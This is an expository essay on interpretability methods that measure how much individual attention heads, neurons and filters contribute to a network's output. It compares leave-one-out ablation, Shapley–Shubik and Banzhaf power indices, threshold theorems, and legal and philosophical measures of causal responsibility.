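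In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a counterweight that was active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and moved an important neuron's output in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, rather than deleting it. A backup's response would stay flat until the shift passed some threshold and then rise, but most responses were close to straight lines. Of 81 later units, mostly single neurons, 68 changed reliably with the size of the shift, 52 of them as counterweights. They chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other units.

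How to interpret a small leave-one-out effect depends on whether the head has a counterweight or a backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct answer's logit and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the head's true net effect. Now suppose there is no counterweight, but an idle backup supplies 0.7 after the ablation. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the head contributed the full 1 to the original answer, so the leave-one-out effect understates what the head did.

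#### When a diffuse result misleads

Backup heads can therefore make a concentrated computation look widely shared. If one head produces an answer and five idle heads can each replace it, all six leave-one-out effects are close to zero. The same is true if six heads contribute equally and any five are enough. The first network can lose five of these heads and still produce the answer, while the second can lose only one, but ablating single heads cannot distinguish them.

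One solution is to ablate a head while holding all later components at their normal outputs. In the first network, ablating the active head then removes the whole contribution to the logit, while in the second, ablating any one head removes a sixth of it. This method measures how much each head contributed in the intact run, but not whether the network needs that head, because it blocks the backups that would keep the answer right.

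Finding the backups requires more than measuring single components in the intact model, because Gong and colleagues proved that a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in those measurements. Their method first ablates the known heads, then ranks the others by how much the effect of ablating each one has grown. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected completed a circuit better than adding random heads did.

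The amount of self-repair can also change with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. In each, they ablated enough name-copying heads to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the lead for the right name recovered completely and ended 0.05 logits above normal. In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead fell by 0.38 logits. One reason was that the heads opposing the right name subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing their opposition could restore less of the lead in the largest model.

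A leave-one-out test would thus make heads with the same direct effect look unimportant in the small model and important in the large one. But larger models still have backups. In a similar experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, preventing selected heads from responding raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. The trend may also depend on the type of ablation, since self-repair did not change steadily with model size when Gupta and colleagues ablated random halves of the heads.

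### Critical neurons

Some small groups of neurons are indispensable. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much each neuron's output changed. They then set the top neurons to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity on a short passage had risen at least tenfold.

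This took between three and nine neurons in 14 of the models, between 10 and 13 in four, and 23, 28 and 45 in the other three. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 after the first neuron was zeroed, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. After the ablation, three models of about this size scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons in these three models raised perplexity only gradually.

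These neurons are critical as a group, but not individually. Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons in a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model running, so none of them has a veto. If we count the collapse as a loss and leave the rest of the network intact, each neuron has a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of 1/15. The four neurons together have a veto, but testing them one at a time would not reveal it.

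A super weight is a closer match to a single point of failure, since removing this one trained number can severely damage a language model. Qin and colleagues note that super weights are in the same place as most of their critical neurons, the step where an MLP block writes its results back to the residual stream. They also mention massive activations, extremely large values that persist at fixed positions through many layers.

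#### Carrying the answer or keeping the network running

The critical neurons probably do not carry particular answers. In each model, the search found the same neurons in texts on different subjects and in five languages, so they cannot be specific to facts such as the capital of France. The size of the collapse also suggests a malfunction rather than missing information. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand for these models. Several models had perplexities in the millions, and one exceeded 10²¹, which means they were confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

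Setting the neurons' outputs to zero may itself cause the collapse. Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing implies that later layers may depend on a large, nearly constant value from these neurons even if it carries no information about the input. Qin and colleagues argue that these are not just neurons with unusually large outputs, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors, but a truly large output would be large at any precision. Their better evidence is that zeroing the neurons with the largest outputs did much less damage. A more direct test would be to replace each critical neuron's output with its average. If the model recovered, it would need only a constant value from each of these neurons to keep working.

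Ahmad and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing a neuron's output with its value on a nearly identical statement with the opposite truth value. This keeps any constant that later layers need and changes only the neuron's information about the verdict. Doing this to one neuron in Llama-3-8B, or to two in each of the other three models, reduced the right verdict's average lead by 53–57%.

Ahmad and colleagues overstate these neurons' share of the effect when they describe it as about half. Swapping replaces a neuron's evidence with evidence for the wrong verdict, rather than just removing it. If the neurons carried the whole effect, the swap would reverse the lead, a reduction of 200%. If the effect is roughly linear, setting the neurons to a neutral value would reduce the lead by about 27%. That is still far more than an equal share for one or two neurons, but on average the models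 favoured the right verdict even after the swap.

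## Why an index can name a few components when the work is shared

A ranking puts some components at the top even when they hardly differ. If a researcher scores thousands of components and ablates the ten with the highest scores, the network can fail even if those ten don't account for most of its performance. This can happen for several reasons, each of which has its own check.

### Rank and share

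Ghorbani and Zou describe the Shapley values of Inception-v3's filters as very sparse, with a few influential filters and the rest close to zero. But if the network's accuracy of 0.74 were split equally among its 17,216 filters, each would get only about 0.00004, less than half the estimator's tolerance. A value "close to zero" may therefore be an ordinary share of the credit. If the 17,116 filters outside the top 100 had values of 0.00003 each, they would look like zero on a plot but together hold 69% of the credit.

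The paper does not report what share of the credit the top filters hold, but its removal experiments allow a rough estimate. Ablating the top ten lowers accuracy by 36 points, or 3.6 points each. A filter gains credit only in orders where the algorithm removes it while the network still works. Since the network fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, this happens in about a tenth of orders. If each of the ten costs 3.6 points whenever it leaves a working network, their combined Shapley value is

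10 × 3.6 × 0.1 = 3.6 points

This is about 5% of the 74 points. Each of the ten filters would have 84 times an equal share of the credit, but the other filters would still have 95% of it.

The estimate ignores interactions. Removing a top filter might lower performance by more than 3.6 points when hundreds of others are already missing, or by less when the other nine still work. A looser limit avoids this problem. In about 35% of random removal orders (0.9¹⁰), the first tenth of the filters includes none of the top ten. The network then fails before the algorithm reaches any of the ten, so other filters get almost all the credit. Unless harmful filters distort the totals, the top ten can therefore hold at most about 65% of the credit. The same reasoning gives a limit of 96% for the top 30, so 30 filters could still hold nearly all of it.

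The direct check is to add up the values of the top filters and divide the sum by the difference in accuracy between the intact network and the fully ablated one.

### The unmeasured tail

This sum is only as accurate as the estimates, and Ghorbani and Zou's two shortcuts save time mainly by measuring the low-ranked filters less. Early truncation leaves 10 to 20 of the 74 points unassigned, or 14–27% of the credit. Dividing by the sum of the estimated values instead of the full 74 points will therefore overstate every filter's share. With 20 points unassigned, the estimated share of the top ten would rise from 4.9% to 6.7%.

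The bandit rule makes the estimates for the tail too low on average, because it stops sampling a filter once the filter seems clearly outside the top 100. A filter whose first samples happen to be low keeps its low estimate, whereas further sampling corrects estimates that start too high. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper objected that it gives no regret bound, meaning a limit on how much worse the sampling rule can do than an ideal one.

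Noise is also large compared with an equal share. Each order uses 128 images, so removing a filter changes the measured accuracy in steps of 1/128, about 180 times an equal share. Most of the 3,000 orders ended before 1,500 filters were removed, so a typical filter was removed from a working network only about 260 times. Over all those removals, a filter with an equal share would reduce the number of correctly classified images by a total of between 16 and 17. If each removal also randomly raised or lowered that number by one, the random error would be about 16 images, as large as the effect.

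Such errors can make some filters appear more valuable than others even when all are equal. Suppose all 17,216 filters had the same true value, and the estimates had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation equal to that value. The 100 highest estimates would average 3.8 times the true value. A researcher can check for this by choosing the top filters using half of the orders and estimating their values from the other half. If filters ranked highly only because of errors, their new estimates will average close to the mean for all filters. Errors alone don't explain the top ranks in Inception-v3, because removing the highest-ranked filters also destroyed accuracy on the separate test images.

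### Near-ties and the Banzhaf index

The normalised Banzhaf index can give nearly all the credit to a component with a modest advantage, as when one with 10% of the weight received 95% of the credit. Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, give an example that does not need unequal weights. A simple majority of n voters decides, unless the two sides differ by fewer than n^(2/3) votes, in which case one particular voter, the judge, decides alone.

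Suppose there are as many voters as Inception-v3 has filters. The judge decides the outcome whenever the gap between the two sides is below 667 votes. When everyone tosses a fair coin, the gap has a standard deviation of 131 votes, so the judge almost always decides, and its Banzhaf index is almost exactly 1 in both the absolute and the normalised form. Its Shapley–Shubik index is only about 3.9%. That index has voters join one side in random order, and the gap between those who have joined and those who haven't is below 667 for only a small part of the order.

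The judge's high Banzhaf score depends on a keep probability of 0.5. At 0.55, the expected gap is about 1,720 votes and the judge almost never decides the outcome. The judge's leave-one-out effect is also zero. A high score that disappears under such a small change reflects a near-tie that the researcher's coin tosses created.

### Scores with only two values

A component can also appear dominant because it happens to push the network across a threshold. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses this problem for experiments that replace a model's internal activity with activity from another prompt. Usually many components contribute and none is decisive, but a score such as accuracy can make one of them look like the only one that matters.

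Suppose one head adds 1.2 to the right answer's logit and ten others add 1 each, for a total of 11.2. The model answers correctly if the total is at least 10.1. Removing the larger head lowers the total to 10 and makes the answer wrong, while removing any one of the other heads lowers it to 10.2 and leaves the answer right.

| Score and measure | Share of the larger head | Share of each other head |
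|---|---|---|
| Total logit, any of the three measures | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| Right or wrong, leave-one-out | 100% | 0% |
| Right or wrong, Shapley–Shubik | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| Right or wrong, normalised Banzhaf | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The leave-one-out test gives the larger head all the credit because only its contribution exceeds the network's lead of 1.1. Averaging over many prompts can remove this effect. If the lead varied evenly between 0 and 2 across prompts, removing a head would change the answer on a share of prompts proportional to its contribution, and the larger head's share of the credit would return to 10.7%. When the score records only whether the answer is right or wrong, a head's dominance on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that the work is concentrated in that head.

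Probabilities have a milder form of the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting level. In their example, when GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location, the probability of the right answer jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and barely responds to changes elsewhere.

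They recommend the logit difference for finding components, and accuracy mainly for confirming a result. The logit difference can mislead too, because damage that makes all answers more equally likely also reduces a wrong answer's lead. They therefore suggest calculating several scores, which takes little computation once the model has run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that changing the score or how the prompt was corrupted could change which components seemed important.

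### Vetoes in narrow layers

Voters who each hold a veto can have equal power despite very unequal weights. In an example from Gafni and colleagues, three voters have weights of 2, k and 1, and all three must agree, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If k is 97, the first voter has a third of the power with 2% of the weight.

A narrow layer can have a similar effect. Suppose a network has a layer of four components, all of them necessary, and a layer of 96 components, any 48 of which are enough. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the wide layer gets the credit when all four narrow-layer components arrive before the 48th component of the wide layer. The chance of this is

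(48 · 49 · 50 · 51) / (97 · 98 · 99 · 100) ≈ 0.064

The four components in the narrow layer therefore share 93.6% of the credit, or 23.4% each, and each of the other 96 gets less than 0.07%. Yet the network needs both layers equally. If the researcher scores each layer as a single component, each layer gets half the credit.

The index correctly identifies the four components as indispensable, but that doesn't mean they do 94% of the computation. Their scores are high partly because their layer has no spare components.

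This may explain part of the pattern in Inception-v3, where many of the 100 highest-scoring filters are in early layers. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that early layers learn general concepts needed for every category. But the first layer also has only 32 filters, and everything the later layers receive passes through them. Ablating random filters from the whole network does not control for this, because a random set of 20 has about a 4% chance of including one from the first layer. A better control would be to ablate random filters drawn from the same layers as the top ones, in the same numbers.

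Li and Subramani used a control of this kind for language models. For each group of components they ablated, they also ablated a random group with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Matching by type matters because an MLP block is much larger than a head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a selected group. In the two Gemma 2 models, one of their two scoring methods selected groups that were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks.

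A unit can also be too small to contain a whole computation. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), computations in attention layers, such as attending to the previous token, often span several heads. A ranking of individual heads can then pick out the one that does the largest part of a computation, even if the others do almost as much.

### Damage from the ablation itself

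Zero ablation can inflate a component's score if later layers depend on a constant part of its output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that replacing activations with zeros or random noise can push a model well outside its usual range of activity. Replacing them with their averages, or with values from other inputs, keeps the model closer to that range.

The extra damage from zeroing heads creates a false concentration only if it is uneven. Suppose ten heads carry equally useful information, and losing any one head's information lowers performance by 1 unit. If zeroing each head lowered performance by 9 units instead, each would still have 10% of the total. But if only one head has a large constant output, and zeroing it lowers performance by 9 units while zeroing each of the others lowers it by 1, that head's share rises to 50%.

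In Li and Janson's experiment on GPT-2 small, the extra damage was large and uneven. Replacement values from a matching sentence with different names caused much less extra damage, since the loss with the best constant was 88.9% of the loss with those values.

Recomputing the scores with a second replacement value can test for this cause. If a component leads because of a constant output, its lead disappears under mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average. Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation, so large constant outputs do not explain their top filters. But fixing hundreds of filters at their averages can still create combinations of outputs that never occur in normal operation.

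### Kalai's theorem and steep removal curves

A network's removal curve can be used to check the whole distribution of credit. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority vote becomes almost certain to pick the better of two candidates as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter independently picks the better one with the same probability, above one half. Kalai (2004), in *Social indeterminacy*, proved that the same holds for a sequence of other voting rules if and only if the largest Shapley–Shubik index of any voter tends to zero.

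In an ablation, p is the probability of keeping each component, and f(p) is the probability of the right answer. If no component's index stays substantial as the networks grow, f jumps from near 0 to near 1 as p passes one half. The threshold interval is the range of p over which f rises from a small value ε to 1 − ε.

One half of the theorem has a short proof, which Kalai and Lifshitz give. A component's index is the integral of its expected gain over all p. Inside the threshold interval the gain is at most 1, so the interval contributes at most its own length. Below and above the interval, the gains of all components together add up to the rise in f, which is at most ε on each side. Therefore

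φᵢ ≤ (length of the interval) + 2ε

If f rises from 1% to 99% over a range of 0.05, no component can have an index above 7%.

The other half, that small indices force a steep curve, is harder to prove and weaker in practice. Kalai and Lifshitz show that if no index exceeds t, the interval is no longer than

C · log(1/ε) / log(1/t)

where C is a constant whose size they do not give. Reducing the largest index from one in a thousand to one in a million only halves this limit.

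They use a game of "tribes" to show that the dependence on t cannot be improved. Suppose a network has 616 components in 88 separate circuits of seven, and any complete circuit is enough to give the right answer. Every component plays the same role, so each has an index of 1/616. Yet f rises from 5% to 95% between p = 0.35 and p = 0.62, a range of 0.27. If the network instead needed a simple majority of its 616 components, the range would be only 0.07. The curve can therefore be fairly gradual even when all components have equal credit.

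#### Does the theorem apply to networks?

Kalai's theorem requires monotonicity, which harmful components violate. It also requires a strong game, in which either a coalition or its complement wins, but never both. Inception-v3 is far from meeting this condition, because it fails with either half of its filters. Kalai and Safra, in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*, state a version without this condition, but the keep probability at which f equals one half must stay away from 0 and 1. For Inception-v3, that probability is above 0.9.

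At such a high keep probability, a steep collapse in accuracy is poor evidence that many components share the work. If a network had 30 indispensable filters and 17,186 that did nothing, it would work only 0.9³⁰, or 4%, of the time with a tenth of its filters missing at random. Its removal curve would look much like that of Inception-v3. The top filters of Inception-v3 cannot all be indispensable in this way, since the network keeps an accuracy of 38% without ten of them, but we could not tell this from the removal curve alone.

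Votes must also be independent. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) point out in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* that if all voters always vote the same way, the majority is right only as often as a single voter, however many there are. The votes are independent if a separate coin toss determines whether each component is ablated, even if the components affect one another's outputs, but not if whole layers are ablated at once.

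Häggström and colleagues also derive a limit with no unknown constant for weighted votes. Let q be the quota as a fraction of the total weight, and let δ be the largest expected gain of any component at a keep probability p above q. When the network loses, the working weight is short of its average by at least p − q of the total. Large shortfalls of this kind can be common only if some component's presence is strongly linked to the result. This gives

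chance of failure ≤ δ · p(1 − p) / (p − q)

With q = 0.5, p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, the network fails at most 2.4% of the time. If it fails 10% of the time instead, some component must have an expected gain of at least 0.042. So a slow rise above the quota suggests a large component, if the network behaves like a weighted vote.

The first half of the theorem implies that if Inception-v3's accuracy rises almost entirely within the last tenth of the range of keep probabilities, and harmful filters are rare, no single filter can receive much more than a tenth of the credit. This rules out one filter receiving most of the credit, but it still allows a filter to receive about 1,700 times an equal share.

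The shape of the curve also depends on the score. A margin may shrink steadily while the answer stays right, and accuracy then collapses when the margin reaches zero. Accuracy averaged over many images can fall gradually even if each image fails abruptly, because different images fail at different points. It therefore helps to plot the margin as well as accuracy, and some single examples as well as the average.

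### When the concentration is partly real

The top filters of Inception-v3 still matter more than most. Removing the top 20 nearly destroyed the network, while removing 20 random filters did little harm. If all filters had equal shares of the credit, the two removals should have done about the same harm. By the rough estimate above, the top ten hold about 5% of the credit, which is a small part of the total but far more than an equal share for 0.06% of the filters.

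A large gap in damage between chosen and random groups is better evidence of unequal credit when the researcher chose the group by its scores than when the researcher searched for the most damaging group, as in the search for critical neurons. In the network with 88 circuits of seven, removing one component from every circuit always destroys the network, while removing 88 components at random almost never does. A search for the most damaging group could find such a set, but a ranking by index could not, because all 616 components have the same index.

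Li and Subramani's comparisons also suggest that some concentration is real. Ablating the selected heads and MLP blocks clearly did more harm than ablating the matched random groups on five of six tasks. The exception was a test of Boolean logic.

But their results also show that we can learn little from this about a particular task. With one scoring method, ablating a task's own group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the groups chosen for other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The two methods also ranked components differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. For the same task, only 23% of the heads and blocks selected by either method were selected by both. Under the first method, the groups for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Two researchers using different methods could therefore each find a small group whose ablation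 lowers accuracy on the same task, but name mostly different components.

### What a claim of dominance should report

Entropy can summarise how evenly the credit is divided, as in Dixit and colleagues' index. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to layers, but without squaring the values first. If p₁, …, p_L are the layers' shares, the measure is

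−(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log L

The same formula works for components if no score is negative, and 1 again means that all shares are equal. For Inception-v3, the value would be 0.98 if the top ten filters held 5% of the credit and the others shared the rest equally. That value correctly indicates a long, even tail, but it does not show that losing those ten filters would halve the accuracy.

A claim that a few components dominate therefore needs several figures. For Inception-v3, some are available or can be estimated:

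| Figure to report | Misreading it guards against | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's share of all credit and its share of the components | Mistaking a high rank for a large share | Top 10: about 5% of credit (estimate), 0.06% of filters |
| Credit that the estimator assigns to no component | Overstating shares after truncation | 14–27% |
| The group's share on samples not used to choose it | Mistaking lucky estimates for high values | Not reported |
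| Accuracy without the group and without random groups of the same size | Treating ordinary components as special | Top 20: 8%; random 20: 74% |
| Accuracy without random groups from the same layers | Mistaking a narrow layer for special components | Not reported |
| Shares at a second keep probability | Mistaking a near-tie for dominance | Not reported |
| Shares under a graded score such as the margin | Crediting whichever component crosses a threshold | Not reported |
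| Shares with a second replacement value | Counting damage from the ablation itself | Not reported |
| Accuracy with only the group working | Treating a necessary group as sufficient | Not reported, but almost certainly near chance for the top 30 |

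## What an index says about the cause of a single output

Suppose the network with four heads of weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a quota of 6 has just answered one prompt correctly. Head A has 5/12 of the credit under both the Shapley–Shubik and the normalised Banzhaf index. It is tempting to conclude that A caused five twelfths of the answer, but there is an argument against reading the index this way:

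1. An index averages a component's effect over many coalitions.
2. Almost all of these coalitions are partly ablated networks, which did not produce the answer.
3. The full network produced the answer.
4. Therefore the index describes a component's capacity to decide answers, not what happened on this occasion.

### Testing the argument

Both indices average a head's contribution over all coalitions of the other heads. When GPT-2 small produces an output normally, all 144 heads are present, but for any one head, the coalition of all the others has a weight of only 1/2¹⁴³ in the Banzhaf index and 1/144 in the Shapley–Shubik index. The averaging makes no difference when the score is a plain sum of the heads' separate contributions, because each head then adds the same amount to every coalition.

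The conclusion follows only if we also assume that we can learn nothing about the answer's cause from a network that did not produce the answer. This assumption would also rule out the leave-one-out test, because the network without A did not produce the answer either. It would rule out any test based on what would have happened without a supposed cause.

A more modest version of the argument would allow only the smallest departure from the actual run, ablating one component. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives an example where this fails. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Lifting it takes two people, but all three lift it together. The rescue would have succeeded without any one of them, so a leave-one-out test credits none of the walkers, just as it credits none of the four heads. To give anyone credit, we have to consider cases where someone else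 is missing too. The theory of causation in *What caused what?* (2017) goes further and uses all the alternative states of a system, so averaging over many cases does not by itself disqualify a measure.

In 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* noted that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since each component usually adds a measurable amount to an effect. A year later, Qin and colleagues found critical neurons that nearly meet this description. Any one of four is enough to keep the model running, although perplexity rises slightly as the others are lost.

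Braham and van Hees also suggest a less hypothetical way to interpret coalitions. When all four heads work, A and B work, so the set {A, B} is part of what happened. Ablating C and D tests whether this set is sufficient. The index then counts sets of conditions that were all present on that occasion. But this interpretation requires that a set that wins alone also wins whatever the other components do. Monotonicity guarantees this, but it fails when some components are harmful.

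#### Idle backups

Idle backups are a better reason to distinguish capacity from cause. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not.

Suppose two networks each have two heads, either of which can produce the answer. In the first network, both heads contribute at the same time. In the second, head 1 produces the answer and head 2 becomes active only if head 1 is ablated. Both networks are right in every coalition except the empty one, so they have the same value function, and each head has an index of 1/2 in both, even though head 2 does nothing in the second network when head 1 is intact. Any formula that uses only the coalitions' scores, whether or not it averages them, gives the same result for both networks.

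*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* says that ablating single components would reveal the active head but not its backup. If the score is win-or-lose and the backup compensates fully, ablating one head at a time would reveal neither head.

The same paper warns that dependence is not always transitive. A hiker sees a boulder, ducks and survives. Surviving depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early head might promote a wrong name and a later head suppress it. If the answer is wrong only when the early head is active without the later one, the leave-one-out effects are 0 for the early head and 1 for the later one. Both indices give the early head −1/2 and the later one 1/2. The negative score correctly describes the early head's tendency to cause errors, but that head did not cause an error in this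 run.

### Influence or a share of a prize

*Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) distinguishes two meanings of power. I-power is a voter's influence over whether a bill passes. P-power is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. I-power does not depend on bargaining, and the result of the vote affects everyone, however they voted. P-power requires voters to make binding agreements about how to divide the prize.

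Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures influence and the Shapley–Shubik index measures shares of a prize. Several voters can be decisive at once, so adding their absolute Banzhaf indices does not give a total amount of influence. Critics of power indices had asked why four Mediterranean governments in the 15-member EU Council would ever vote as a bloc, since this would reduce their combined normalised Banzhaf index from 0.322 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover replied that, even if it were meaningful to compare a bloc's index with a sum of separate indices, the bloc's absolute index would be 0.355, higher than the separate governments' sum of 0.325.

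A network's output is more like a bill put to a vote than a prize to be divided, because heads do not bargain and receive nothing when the answer is right. If the question is which heads can change an answer, the efficiency axiom, which requires the heads' credits to add up to a fixed total, therefore has no basis in how the network works.

Efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to the total, is still a reasonable bookkeeping rule when a researcher has a total to divide. If ablating every filter lowers accuracy by 74 points, for example, a list of scores that accounts for all 74 can be useful. But when two heads are both necessary for an answer, giving each half of the score is a convention, since neither head produced half of the answer.

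*On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) defends that index as a possible measure of influence by deriving it without assuming that the voters' indices sum to 1. The derivation uses the usual transfer and dummy axioms and a property of games where no voter has a veto. In these games, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index equals the average of its indices in the games that result from removing each voter in turn. For example, head A has an index of 0 when A itself is removed, 1/2 without B, 1/2 without C and 2/3 without D, and the average is 5/12, which is A's index in the full game. The Banzhaf index lacks this property, since its average for A is 7/16 but its value in the full game is 5/8.

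Haimanko proves that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies both axioms and has this property in at least one suitable game for each voter and set of voters. The total of 1 then follows from these conditions and does not have to be assumed. However, the average includes a zero for the case where A is missing, and it is not obvious why A's influence in the intact network should depend on that case.

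### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure for single events. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0, so that no voter could have changed the result alone. For each voter, they find k, the fewest other votes that would have to change before that voter became decisive. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five others must change sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has a degree of 1. The degrees in the 11–0 case add up to 11/6, so they are not shares, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they do not behave like probabilities either.

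In the four-head network, the corresponding change is to ablate another head. A becomes decisive if any one of the others is ablated, B if A or C is, C if A or B is, and D only if A is. Each head needs only one change to become decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2, although the indices give them credit in the ratio 5:3:3:1. The degree depends only on the smallest number of changes needed to make a head decisive, while the indices also depend on how many decisive cases there are.

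The curve of expected gains shows the connection. In a voting game, when the keep probability p is close to 1,

fᵢ(p) ≈ mᵢ(1 − p)ᵏ

where mᵢ is the number of sets of k other components whose removal makes i decisive. For A, B, C and D, k is 1 and mᵢ is 3, 2, 2 and 1. The degree of responsibility uses k and ignores mᵢ.

The degree of responsibility is better at showing how fragile an output is than at ranking components. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance, because a system can survive any two simultaneous failures if no component has a degree above 1/3. They also concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name, since a voter who wins an election 1–0 has the same degree as a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 vote. When calculated only among the winning voters, the Shapley–Shubik and normalized Banzhaf indices are both 1 for the first voter and 1/100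 for the second.

Chockler and Halpern propose weights to account for unequal contributions. A component's degree of responsibility becomes its weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other components that must change for the output to depend on it. In their example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another leaves 100. They give each person an unweighted degree of 1/2 and expect the weights to give them different degrees. But removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse, so both degrees are 1 under their definition, with or without weights.

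The weighted formula does separate the four heads, with degrees of 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. But it gives B and C different degrees even though they are interchangeable. The degrees also depend on which weights the researcher uses to describe the game. Weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 with a quota of 5 give exactly the same winning coalitions, but the degrees become 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4.

Unlike an index, the original definition can distinguish Suzy from Billy, because it can use facts about what happened between the throws and the breaking of the bottle. Chockler and Halpern add variables for whose rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw. Suzy's degree of responsibility is then 1 and Billy's is 0. If we rule out the case where Billy's accurate throw misses, Suzy's degree falls to 1/2, but Billy's is still 0. Ablating a head while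 holding its backups at their normal outputs uses the same idea.

#### One prompt or many

Chockler and Halpern's firing squad example shows why the score must come from the output in question. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is their expected responsibility before shooting.

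An index for average accuracy doesn't show which heads caused a particular output. Suppose each of ten heads alone handles a different tenth of the prompts. Each has an index of 1/10 for overall accuracy, but on any given prompt one head has an index of 1 and the others have 0.

### Degrees of causation

Braham and van Hees start from the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which legal theorists use to identify causes. A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that all occurred and were together sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without that condition. In the jogger example, each walker passes because each belongs to a pair that could have lifted the trunk.

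Something either passes the test or fails it, but the number of sets in which it is necessary can vary. Braham and van Hees count these sets for each person and divide by the total, so the shares add up to 1. When every component works, the calculation includes all coalitions and gives the normalised Banzhaf index.

Lawyers usually require a sufficient set to be minimal, so that every member is necessary. Braham and van Hees reject this requirement for measuring degrees of causation. Their example is a five-member committee, but it applies equally to a network with one strong attention head and four weak ones. The network answers correctly if the strong head works or if at least three of the weak ones do. The strong head belongs to only one minimal set, the one containing only itself, while each weak head belongs to three. Counting minimal sets therefore ranks the strong head last, even though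 it can produce the right answer alone and the weak heads need at least three working to do so.

| Measure | A | B and C, each | D | Strong head | Each weak head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of minimal sets | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Degree of causation | 5/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 11/23 | 3/23 |
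| Coleman's power to prevent | 5/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 11/21 | 3/21 |

The strong and weak heads have the same degree of responsibility because removing two other heads is enough to make either kind decisive. The strong head becomes decisive when two weak heads are missing, and a weak head becomes decisive when the strong head and one other weak head are missing.

#### Shares or absolute amounts

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, accept the NESS test but object to turning the counts into shares. If three heads all work, each gets a share of 1/3 whether the answer needs all three or only two, although any one of them could have prevented the answer if it needed all three. They recommend Coleman's power to prevent action instead, which gives each head 1 when all three are needed and 1/2 when two are enough.

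They also show that a contributor's share can fall when its contribution grows. Seven firms dump 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units of a toxin into a river, and 11 units are enough to kill the fish. The largest polluter's share is 11/23, or 47.8%. If that firm takes over one of the smallest firms and dumps that firm's unit as well, its share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%. Its power to prevent is 1 in both cases, because the fish would have survived without its toxin.

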